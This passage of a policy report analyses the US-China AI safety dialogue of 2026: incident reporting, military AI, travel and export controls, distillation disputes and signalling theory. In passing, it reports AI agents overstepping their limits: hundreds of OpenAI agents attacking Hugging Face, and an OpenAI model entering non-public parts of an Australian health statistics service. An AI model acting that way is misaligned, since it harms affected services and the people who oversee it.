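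The leaders' own remarks matched the agreement less closely. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying at the start of the summit that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the dialogue a narrower purpose than Xi had, saying that the two leaders had agreed to make good use of it and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang's description is close to what Bessent had said in May about non-state actors. The two governments' stated aims overlap most clearly on misuse.

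### A channel without a threshold

An incident channel needs someone to answer it, and both sides have to know which events call for a message and roughly what happens afterwards. On 17 November, almost two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found none of this in the governments' public statements, though the governments may have settled some of it privately. Huxiu's commentary, written just after the summit, called the channel a concept and said that China had not clearly named anyone to run its end, although Bessent was in charge on the American side.

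The threshold is the hardest part to settle because it depends on who decides. Bessent first spoke of incidents that threaten national security. If the country where an incident happens decides whether it threatens national security, that country can keep quiet about anything embarrassing. If the other country can decide, Washington could demand an explanation whenever a Chinese company's new model alarms it, and Beijing could do the same after an American accident. Huxiu's commentary says China insists on reciprocity and does not want one side to control the definition.

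It is unclear whether the US government would have had to tell China about the July attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents if the channel had existed. Hugging Face is an American company, but people around the world download models from its site, and an observer in another country might not have known at first whether a company, a criminal group or a government was responsible.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, has gone further than either government in describing what the channel needs. In its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations says that time had been very short, so the two sides planned to move on to specific problems in November. The article itself says the countries should agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss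 of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report.

That last item is surprising in a publication so close to the state, because it would turn an exchange of warnings into an obligation with consequences. But the list is the article's own, and the anonymous negotiator does not endorse it. The article also calls for placing AI in a wider framework with more countries, which is the usual Chinese position and would slow the whole process.

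The plan also leaves out companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up the mechanism but that it lacked private-sector involvement. A company would be the first to discover most serious accidents with frontier models, and a government can only pass on what the company tells it. California and New York require large developers to report certain incidents, but the reports go to state authorities. The Chinese emergency guidelines do not mention loss of control. Without better domestic reporting, the officials running the channel in both countries could first learn about an incident from the news.

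### Whether the November dialogue took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

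Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) again gives AI one sentence, which reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The sentence presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, but the summary reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship as a whole. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the same day, suggests that the two leaders were moving in opposite directions.

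It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November, or who attended if it did. The leaders talked about AI, but the September agreement had promised a separate exchange. In a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), Gilad Abiri still described the next session as scheduled for that month. He may have been relying on the September announcement, so his wording does not rule out an earlier session. Officials could also have met quietly in Shenzhen or held a session in the last week of November.

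If a session did take place, who attended would matter almost as much as the agenda. Sending testing specialists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or from the working group that writes China's AI safety standards would suggest that Beijing wanted to discuss how models behave. Sending another delegation of trade officials and diplomats would repeat the problem Singer saw in Geneva.

Abiri also argues that incident warnings help only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's comments about testing also concerned the period before release. But exchanging testing methods would leave each country free to ignore them, while Abiri wants the governments to discuss requirements.

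### Humans in military decisions

The day after the leaders met, Bessent made the boldest claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

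In one interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope. Besides "any military decisions", he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target, or a defence system shooting down a missile in seconds. The other two versions could leave both to machines, as long as a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because someone who approves a list of targets without reading it has been involved.

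The Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention military AI. Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control is compatible with Bessent's claim, but Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific agreement, or Xi may have accepted the point in conversation while his officials preferred not to publish it. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Until China confirms it or someone publishes a text, it is safest to say only that an American Treasury secretary says there is an agreement. In Lima, by comparison, both governments put the commitment in writing.

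China's earlier positions make it plausible that Xi would agree to such a sentence, but they also suggest that it might change little. In 2018 China told a UN meeting on conventional weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not extend that support to a ban on developing them. It also defined these weapons very narrowly. To count, a weapon had to operate without any human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to switch off, kill without distinguishing between targets, and learn to do things its makers had not expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition however autonomous it was, so China could support a ban and go on building highly autonomous systems.

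China's record on military declarations is mixed. In February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a modest call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague. China declined to endorse the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in September 2024, which the United States supported. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed. The United States also has reservations about binding rules. Its defence policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate, and it has opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

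Both governments can therefore say sincerely that humans should be involved in military decisions, because each remains free to decide how. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication would be a good place to make the idea more precise, for example by specifying which systems it covers and how one side could ask the other whether a person had ordered an action. The text announced in September includes no commitment to do this.

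### What each side holds against the other

American officials have publicly described what they want from the talks in much more detail than Chinese officials have. Bessent has listed runaway agents, non-state actors, testing before release and human judgment. China's official summaries mention the dialogue and the channel but include almost nothing about their contents. Xiao Qian's complaint that Beijing had no clear public agenda fits this pattern. If Chinese negotiators are equally reserved in private, the Americans will have explained their worries at length and learned little about Chinese accidents, tests or unreleased models.

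The Chinese side has a reason to listen more than it speaks. China is behind and can learn from American methods, while an honest account of its own models would reveal how far behind it is and where its safeguards are weakest. Chinese officials can also learn about many American failures without asking, because American companies publish them. OpenAI, for instance, has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities but has not published those tests. If each side shared only what it had already made public, the Americans would contribute far more.

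But Americans can be reticent too. Singer wants firm limits on what his own government discloses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

Chinese complaints are mostly about what Washington does outside the talks. In Geneva, the complaint was about chip controls. In 2026, Wang Yi stated the grievance as a set of principles when he briefed reporters on Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that he defined fairness as rejecting zero-sum competition and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and said that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China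 sees the "zero sum" mindset, in which Washington tries to widen its lead, as the main problem.

American officials gave new grounds for this complaint in November. On the Monday before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction, because he thought keeping a human involved in military operations had nothing to do with competition. Chinese officials who see safety talks as part of the wider relationship are unlikely to separate safety from competition so completely.

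These grievances have not stopped the meetings so far. Chinese negotiators went to New York after the accusations of 8 September, and Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after the new chip restrictions. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to finish the tariff cuts and decide what happens to their trade truce. The officials responsible for both would also have to give the incident channel a telephone number.

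## What restricts open discussion and joint work

Researchers in China and the United States can usually talk to each other about AI safety, but doing research together is much harder. Beijing requires some AI staff to get permission before going abroad, and people who speak publicly about AI in China have to respect the government's priority on development. In the United States, export controls have made some safety organisations afraid of joint projects that the law may well allow.

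*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which countries agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue it together. Signing a declaration is an example of coordination, and testing a model together is an example of collaboration. Travel limits and export controls mostly obstruct collaboration, because it requires people, data or tools to cross a border.

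### Development comes first

Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop China from catching up with the United States. A Chinese researcher can publish a test for self-replicating models without contradicting this position, but calling for a joint pause would contradict it, because a pause would leave the United States ahead.

Other governments have taken up the objection. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

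Priorities also affect which subjects come up. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community thinks less about AGI timelines and intelligence explosions than about practical applications. An American who opens a meeting by asking about an intelligence explosion may hear little back because few people there have worked on the subject, even if nobody has told them to avoid it.

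American pressure may reinforce the priority China gives to AI capabilities. Charles Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire these capabilities because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. But the controls cannot fully explain that drive. As Labenz points out on The Cognitive Revolution, China made AI a priority in its 2016 Five-Year Plan, years before the chip controls. Still, new restrictions probably make it harder for a cautious official to argue for moving slowly.

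Few subjects seem completely off limits. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from CISS, Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua, Chinese veterans of Track 2 talks publicly discussed the risks of AI in early-warning and command systems, the safety of frontier models, and how to govern open-source AI. People are more often reticent when an answer would mean criticising official policy, as with the expert who paused before telling Colville that open source did not worry him.

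Officials are even more guarded. American negotiators complained to Labenz that they explained their concerns candidly, while their Chinese counterparts said almost nothing, took the information home and came back six months or a year later with a few talking points. This is one side's account, and Labenz does not identify the talks. But Chinese negotiators would be expected to behave this way if they need several ministries to approve a position before they can express it.

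### Permission to travel

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad. Senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information have long faced similar limits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), so the main change was to extend them to private companies.

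By late September the authorities had told some founders and executives in AI and semiconductors that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?"), a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says the extension was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted employee's family. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for both the original limits and the extension.

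Public border rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The CAC said the rules were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

These measures appear intended to keep technology and talent in China, not to prevent talks about safety. But the engineers who know most about how a Chinese frontier model works are also the most likely to need permission to travel. A meeting in London can therefore attract a well-known professor more easily than someone from DeepSeek's training team. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei still contributed to the Singapore Consensus in May, though they may have done so without travelling.

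The October draft controls on exporting tools that find software vulnerabilities could make researchers more cautious. A researcher would have good reason to ask a lawyer before explaining such a tool to foreign colleagues.

Holding the meeting in China creates a different problem because some Americans are reluctant to go. Employees of American frontier companies told Labenz they would love to go but thought it too dangerous. Others hoped to work in government and feared a visit would interfere with a security clearance. The fear of travelling has some basis. In June 2026 Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, an American expert on Myanmar, over accusations of endangering national security, and Washington considers him wrongfully detained. His work had no reported connection to AI. Labenz thinks the president could ease the worry about clearances by announcing that a trip to China would not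 count against anyone.

### Few independent organisations

China has few non-profits like MIRI, where Americans who disagree with their government's approach to AI can argue against it for a living. Most people who work on AI safety in China therefore do so at universities, state-backed laboratories and large companies.

The Carnegie Endowment describes CnAISDA, for example, as the result of years of strategic positioning by major policy figures, who were responding to distinctive domestic priorities as well as to the international discussion of frontier risks. Such figures can bring an idea to senior officials, which most American campaigners cannot easily do. They also have strong reasons to present safety as a way to support development, and not to propose halting it.

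The arrangement also makes it harder to find partners. An American charity looking for an independent Chinese counterpart will often find a state-backed laboratory instead, which its lawyers will be less comfortable with. Concordia AI is the clearest exception. The new hub at Tsinghua could become another if its private funding lasts, although it belongs to a university.

It is hard to say how much research China loses this way, because a project that nobody dared to propose leaves no trace.

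### American groups that turn partners down

American safety organisations repeatedly told Labenz that the US government could portray almost anything they did with Chinese partners as a breach of export controls. They were more afraid of their own government than of China's. Chinese researchers told him that the Americans had turned down their proposals for joint projects, and he says some Chinese researchers have begun to refuse in return.

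Labenz suspects that the organisations got over-cautious advice. A lawyer will list few things when asked what is certainly safe and many when asked what might cause trouble. He urges the organisations to be braver, but admits that this is easy for him to say.

The rules are more permissive than the groups' behaviour suggests. According to the international law firm Mayer Brown (2026), US controls on dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses, do not cover technology that arises from fundamental research. To qualify, the results must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must intend to publish them and accept no restrictions for national security or proprietary reasons. The rules then generally permit collaboration even with nationals of "countries of concern". Other work may need a licence.

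A joint paper on how published open-weight models respond to dangerous requests would probably qualify for the exemption, but a joint test of an American company's unreleased model probably would not, because the company would insist on confidentiality. Some safety research falls in between. For example, a team studying whether AI can help someone make a pathogen might responsibly withhold its most dangerous findings, which could put part of the work outside the exemption.

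Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, confirms these legal risks. Sharing certain biological information with a foreign expert can count as a "deemed export" even if the expert is in San Francisco. Government approval can take a month or more, while AI companies want to finish their tests within weeks, so they can delay a release, use only American testers, or risk penalties. This supports Labenz's account of the fear, but it concerns companies that test their own models and does not show that non-profits are rejecting Chinese partners.

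Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes that the controls hinder engagement with Chinese researchers, though its author supports them and works on them. The essay also points out that some engagement, for instance on safety frameworks, has succeeded while the controls were in force.

Universities seem less inhibited. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American authors in AI safety research, and that it kept that position through 2022, the last year in their data. Academics publish most of their work, so they fit the exemption more easily than a testing organisation that has signed confidentiality agreements with American developers. Labenz's account is therefore credible for the groups he spoke to, but it doesn't mean that American and Chinese scientists have stopped working together.

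The US government gave the lawyers another reason for caution in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Tech Policy Press explains that the rules had long covered software, source code and non-public technical data, but officials were now applying them to a model that customers use over the internet. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the government removed the controls as abruptly as it had imposed them. A small non-profit cannot easily plan a two-year project around rules that change so quickly.

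Labenz proposes that the US government declare research on AI safety and control permissible, whatever it decides about chips. Such a declaration would help most with the publishable research that groups are now avoiding unnecessarily, and the government would give up very little by making it. It would not settle what to do with confidential models or dangerous biology.

### What the disputes do to trust

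The person who told Labenz "There could be war" leads an AI policy think tank affiliated with a Chinese university. He began with a dull, polished presentation about his institute's international meetings, but became angry when the conversation turned to American policy. He said Xi had given Trump a banquet in the Forbidden City, and Trump had imposed another tariff as soon as he got home. He asked Labenz to imagine a guest who ate his host's best food, then left and insulted him.

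Labenz asked what an American who wanted a better relationship should do. The think-tank head said he would relax the export controls first.

The request for looser US restrictions is consistent across accounts, though any Chinese policy expert has a national interest in making it. Graylin's contacts at WAIC wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its lists, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests for the September summit. The think-tank head thought relaxing the controls would help break the ice but, by Labenz's account, did not say what China would do about AI safety in return.

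Americans also have a grievance, over distillation. In a September advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American systems since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the methods, which they say included shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that got around geographic restrictions.

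Xiao Qian had already answered similar complaints in April, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She writes that distillation is common, its legal status is ambiguous and American companies have used similar methods on each other. She also argues that Washington increasingly uses security to decide who gets access to advanced technology. Her reply answers the objection to the technique well, but it is weaker on the objection to disguised access, because a company can break a supplier's terms of use with an ordinary technique.

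The dispute makes each side less likely to believe the other's promises. If Beijing knew about the campaigns, as the agencies think likely, Americans will doubt that it would enforce a safety agreement against the same companies. Chinese officials who already suspect that "security" means keeping China behind will take the accusation as confirmation.

The Chinese government may not be entirely ignoring Chinese companies' use of American models. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, relays a Gizmodo report that the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. If the report is right, at least one Chinese regulator had its own reasons to look into the practice.

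The accusations also make safety research harder. The six companies build many of China's leading models, so anyone who wants to help make those models safer has to approach a company that three American agencies have publicly accused. The agencies also say that Chinese companies extracted models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Outside safety researchers want to read this reasoning to find out why a model behaved badly, but a developer that hides it from competitors will often hide it from these researchers too.

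### The case for controls, and against trading them for promises

Supporters of export controls want to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes this aim but warns that controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. Amodei wants a slowdown and also believes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world.

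Silicon Ranch defends the controls on safety grounds. It argues that the danger grows as more people acquire powerful AI, and that the controls limit how many do. The controls may also make it harder for an authoritarian government to use AI for mass surveillance and other abuses. The essay admits that this argument has a weak point when Americans present it to Chinese colleagues, because people may agree that few should control powerful AI but will still disagree about who should.

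Labenz is sceptical of the controls but accepts that they limit Chinese companies, noting that Moonshot had to suspend new paid subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it was short of chips. But he also cites Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that trained its LongCat model entirely on Huawei's chips and, by his account, came close to the frontier. He thinks the policy makes sense mainly for people who expect superintelligence very soon and believe that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage. Even then, a delay makes the world safer only if American companies spend the extra time on safety.

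Singer rejects trading "chips for safety" and considers a grand bargain to end the wider AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He wants talks limited to extreme risks, which both governments already have an interest in managing. On that view, a chips-for-safety deal would give Beijing chips for promising to do what is already in its own interest.

Trading chips for safety promises would also be uneven. China could use the chips immediately, and Washington could not take them back. A promise to test models carefully is difficult to check, especially if China refuses the "intrusive audits" that Cai Cuihong opposes, and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not keep them. Offering chips could even encourage Beijing to withhold safety measures it would otherwise have taken, so that it had something to trade.

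Renting computing power to Chinese companies would solve part of this problem, because American providers could cut them off if China broke an agreement. Silicon Ranch suggests restricting chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. In November, Washington instead introduced restrictions on data centres abroad.

Labenz proposes selling chips to China in exchange for Chinese companies building factories in the United States and sharing their knowledge of batteries, solar power and robotics. Americans could see whether a factory existed, which they could not do with a safety culture. But the deal would strengthen Chinese AI, so it would not satisfy anyone whose main fear is a Chinese lead.

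The objections to trading chips for cooperation on safety are strong, but they do not apply to every concession. For example, clarifying the rules on joint research would not give China any chips.

### How safety research gives things away

Governments would have reasons for caution even if they trusted each other more, because safety research can make AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This can make the model safer, but it also improves its performance. A country that shares a better version of the method may help its rival build a stronger product, and the country in the lead has more to lose from sharing.

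Safety tests can reveal secrets. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to know which steps are difficult, and a good set of questions could help an attacker identify them. Estimating what an AI-driven cyberattack would do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government wants to give a rival.

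Checking compliance also carries risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to confirm how much computing power it has might also learn about its security systems. If two countries develop the checking software together, one could hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Rivals have managed such problems before by limiting in advance what each would learn. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without disclosing sensitive facts about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

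### From shared threats to military systems

The conversations, proposals and disputes so far suggest a rough order of sensitivity, from the easiest subject to the hardest.

| Subject | How freely people discuss it | What they can share | What they hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Most freely | Types of threat, definitions of incidents | Intelligence, weaknesses in their own networks |
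| Evaluation methods | Fairly freely | Test design, ways to organise red teams | Prompts that extract dangerous information, specialist weapons knowledge |
| Model internals | Freely for open models, little for closed ones | Published research, open weights | Closed weights, training data, engineering details |
| Compute | Freely as a trade complaint, little in detail | General ideas for verifying its use | Chip supplies, hardware design, data-centre security |
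| Military systems | Mostly as principles | Human control, crisis communication | Capabilities, targeting, command procedures |

Experts disagree about whether to start with evaluations. Singer would open official talks with them, while Bucknall and colleagues consider them harder to work on together than shared protocols or research on verification. The disagreement is limited, because Singer would keep the most sensitive contents out of the talks. He also wants American officials to work closely with developers to avoid revealing trade secrets by accident. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know, although governments can still fight over whose standard becomes the international one.

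Chinese developers share more about their models' internals than American developers do. Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model, study how it works and search it for backdoors, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with Claude or GPT. Labenz fears that export controls will erode this American advantage. If Chinese developers move to Huawei chips and redesign their algorithms to suit them, the two countries' systems could grow so different that neither country could judge what the other's systems can do.

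Compute is difficult to discuss because almost any honest answer has commercial or legal consequences. A Chinese company that described its chips in detail might expose a supplier to American penalties. Xu's group avoided smuggling altogether as a topic.

People can explain how a false alarm from a military system might start a war without describing their own country's warning network. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that later official meetings could take up sensitive issues such as AI weapons and distillation, once the two sides trust each other more.

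## How well willingness to talk predicts cooperation

Chen's forecast is based on the assumption that talking builds trust and that trust makes harder agreements possible. But a government that planned to break an agreement would have many of the same reasons to be friendly as one that planned to keep it, so friendly talk alone is weak evidence that a government will keep its agreements. Talk is better evidence on subjects where both governments want the same outcome.

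### When talk is believable

Talk can be informative even when lying carries no direct penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, then the receiver takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under certain assumptions, messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

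A simplified version of the model applies to warnings about AI accidents. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has an accident that is equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 100. Washington wants to respond in exact proportion, while Beijing always wants a response 10 points milder. Washington could not trust an exact number from Beijing, because Beijing would always have a reason to understate the severity. But it could trust a cruder report, in which "minor" meant anything below 70 and "serious" anything above.

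Washington would answer "minor" with a response of 35 and "serious" with 85, the middle of each range. After an accident of exactly 70, Beijing would want a response of 60, halfway between those two, so it would be indifferent between the two words. It would prefer to say "minor" for a milder accident and "serious" for a worse one, so it would have no reason to lie. If Beijing wanted a response 25 or more points milder than Washington did, it would sometimes have a reason to lie wherever the dividing line was, and Washington would learn nothing from the message.

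*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes how a sender can reveal everything if both parties want the same thing, while talk conveys no information if one party's gain is always the other's loss. China and the United States are somewhere between these extremes, and how closely their interests align depends on the subject. Both want to keep terrorists from making pathogens, so a Chinese warning about a plot would be fairly believable, more so than a Chinese account of how advanced China's own models are.

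### Signals that cost something

When governments' interests are too far apart for talk to be believable, a government needs a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he notes that real leaders sometimes do.

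The Chinese and American governments would both find it difficult to bind themselves to promises about AI. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so breaking a promise to Washington would probably do them little political harm at home. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

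Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply these ideas to AI in a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They use the four types of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities |
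| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them over time | More interpretable models, work on standards |

An expensive action is a good signal of willingness to cooperate only if a government unwilling to cooperate would be less likely to take it. China delayed its companies' chatbots in 2023, but a government that cared only about controlling speech would have done the same. Accounting for chips in data centres would be a better signal, because it would expose information that a government planning to cheat would want to hide.

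### An illustrative calculation

A calculation can clarify the difference between evidence that is easy for a government to give and evidence that requires sacrifice. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate China's real intentions. If 20 out of 100 governments would keep an AI agreement that required sacrifice and the other 80 would break it, then with no other evidence, the chance that any one of them would keep it is 20 per cent.

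Suppose that 20 of 100 governments would keep an agreement and 80 would break it. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those that would keep it talk in a friendly way about AI safety, and so do 70 per cent of those that would break it. Then 74 governments talk this way, and 18 of them would keep the agreement. Friendly talk therefore raises the chance that a government would keep the agreement only from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent.

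Now suppose that half the keepers do something costly, such as holding back a valuable model until foreign experts have tested it, but only 10 per cent of the breakers do. That group has ten keepers and eight breakers, so the chance that any one of them is a keeper rises from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent.

An act is stronger evidence of future cooperation the more common it is among governments that keep agreements than among those that break them. If the starting odds that a government will keep an agreement are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, an act that requires sacrifice raises them to 5 to 4, because it is five times as common among governments that keep agreements. Friendly talk is only about 1.3 times as common among them, so it raises the odds to about 1.3 to 4. The results also depend on the starting chance and on whether insincere governments have other reasons to make the sacrifice.

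| Starting chance | After friendly talk (90% of keepers, 70% of breakers) | After a costly act (50% and 10%) | After a costly act that breakers often take for other reasons (50% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 21% | 8% |
| 20% | 24% | 56% | 29% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% | 63% |

Someone who starts out very suspicious of China will still be suspicious after it takes a step that requires sacrifice, and with some reason. If insincere governments often have their own motives for taking such a step, it is not much better evidence of sincerity than talk.

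A refusal to talk would be more informative than talk. On the same assumptions, only 2 keepers but 24 breakers would refuse, so a refusal would reduce the chance from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Chinese willingness to discuss AI safety is therefore valuable mainly because a refusal would be a bad sign.

Repeated friendly conversations raise the chance of cooperation less than they seem to, because they are not independent evidence. A government that has decided to sound friendly will do so every time, and visitors on the same tour often hear the same people. Five such conversations would raise the chance from 20 to about 47 per cent only if each were independent.

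Nobody knows the true percentages, and people estimate them from their existing views. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested this on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how the legislators judged another country's resolve, but how credible they found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. An American hawk and an American dove could therefore draw different conclusions if Beijing delayed a model.

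### Military talks and unanswered calls

The closest precedent for the AI dialogue is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which covers ships and aircraft. US Defense Secretary William Perry visited China in October 1994, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, visited the United States in December 1996. According to Thayer (2012), the Americans presented a draft agreement on safety at sea and in the air at the second meeting. The two defence ministries signed the final agreement in January 1998.

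The Americans had hoped the 1998 agreement would provide a way to stop incidents from escalating, but it only committed the two sides to more talks, as The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017) explains. In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The talks did not produce rules of conduct until 2014. Dangerous encounters continued after that, and in autumn 2023 the Pentagon accused Chinese warplanes of many risky manoeuvres near American and allied aircraft.

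The talks often broke down. The 2020 session failed; the Americans said the Chinese had not turned up, and the Chinese said the Americans had tried to force the agenda (Ng, *US and China maritime defence talks to resume*). Beijing suspended the talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. They resumed in April 2024 with the first meeting since December 2021 (The Washington Times, 2024).

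In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue from this history that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. The agreement did last more than 25 years, but that is a low standard for a mechanism meant to prevent collisions. In this case, willingness to talk predicted further talks and, much later, some modest rules.

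Friendly talk may not have caused the agreement. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 had just reminded both militaries how easily they could end up fighting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, military contacts were also unusually close in 1997 and 1998, so the signing may reflect a good period in the wider relationship.

Crisis lines have a worse record. Beijing and Washington set up a leaders' hotline in 1998, after a period of improving relations. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the 2001 collision. The defence ministries agreed on a separate line in 2008. China left it dormant during Pelosi's visit and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. A call on the defence line also requires 48 hours'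 notice, so the line would be nearly useless in a fast-moving AI incident.

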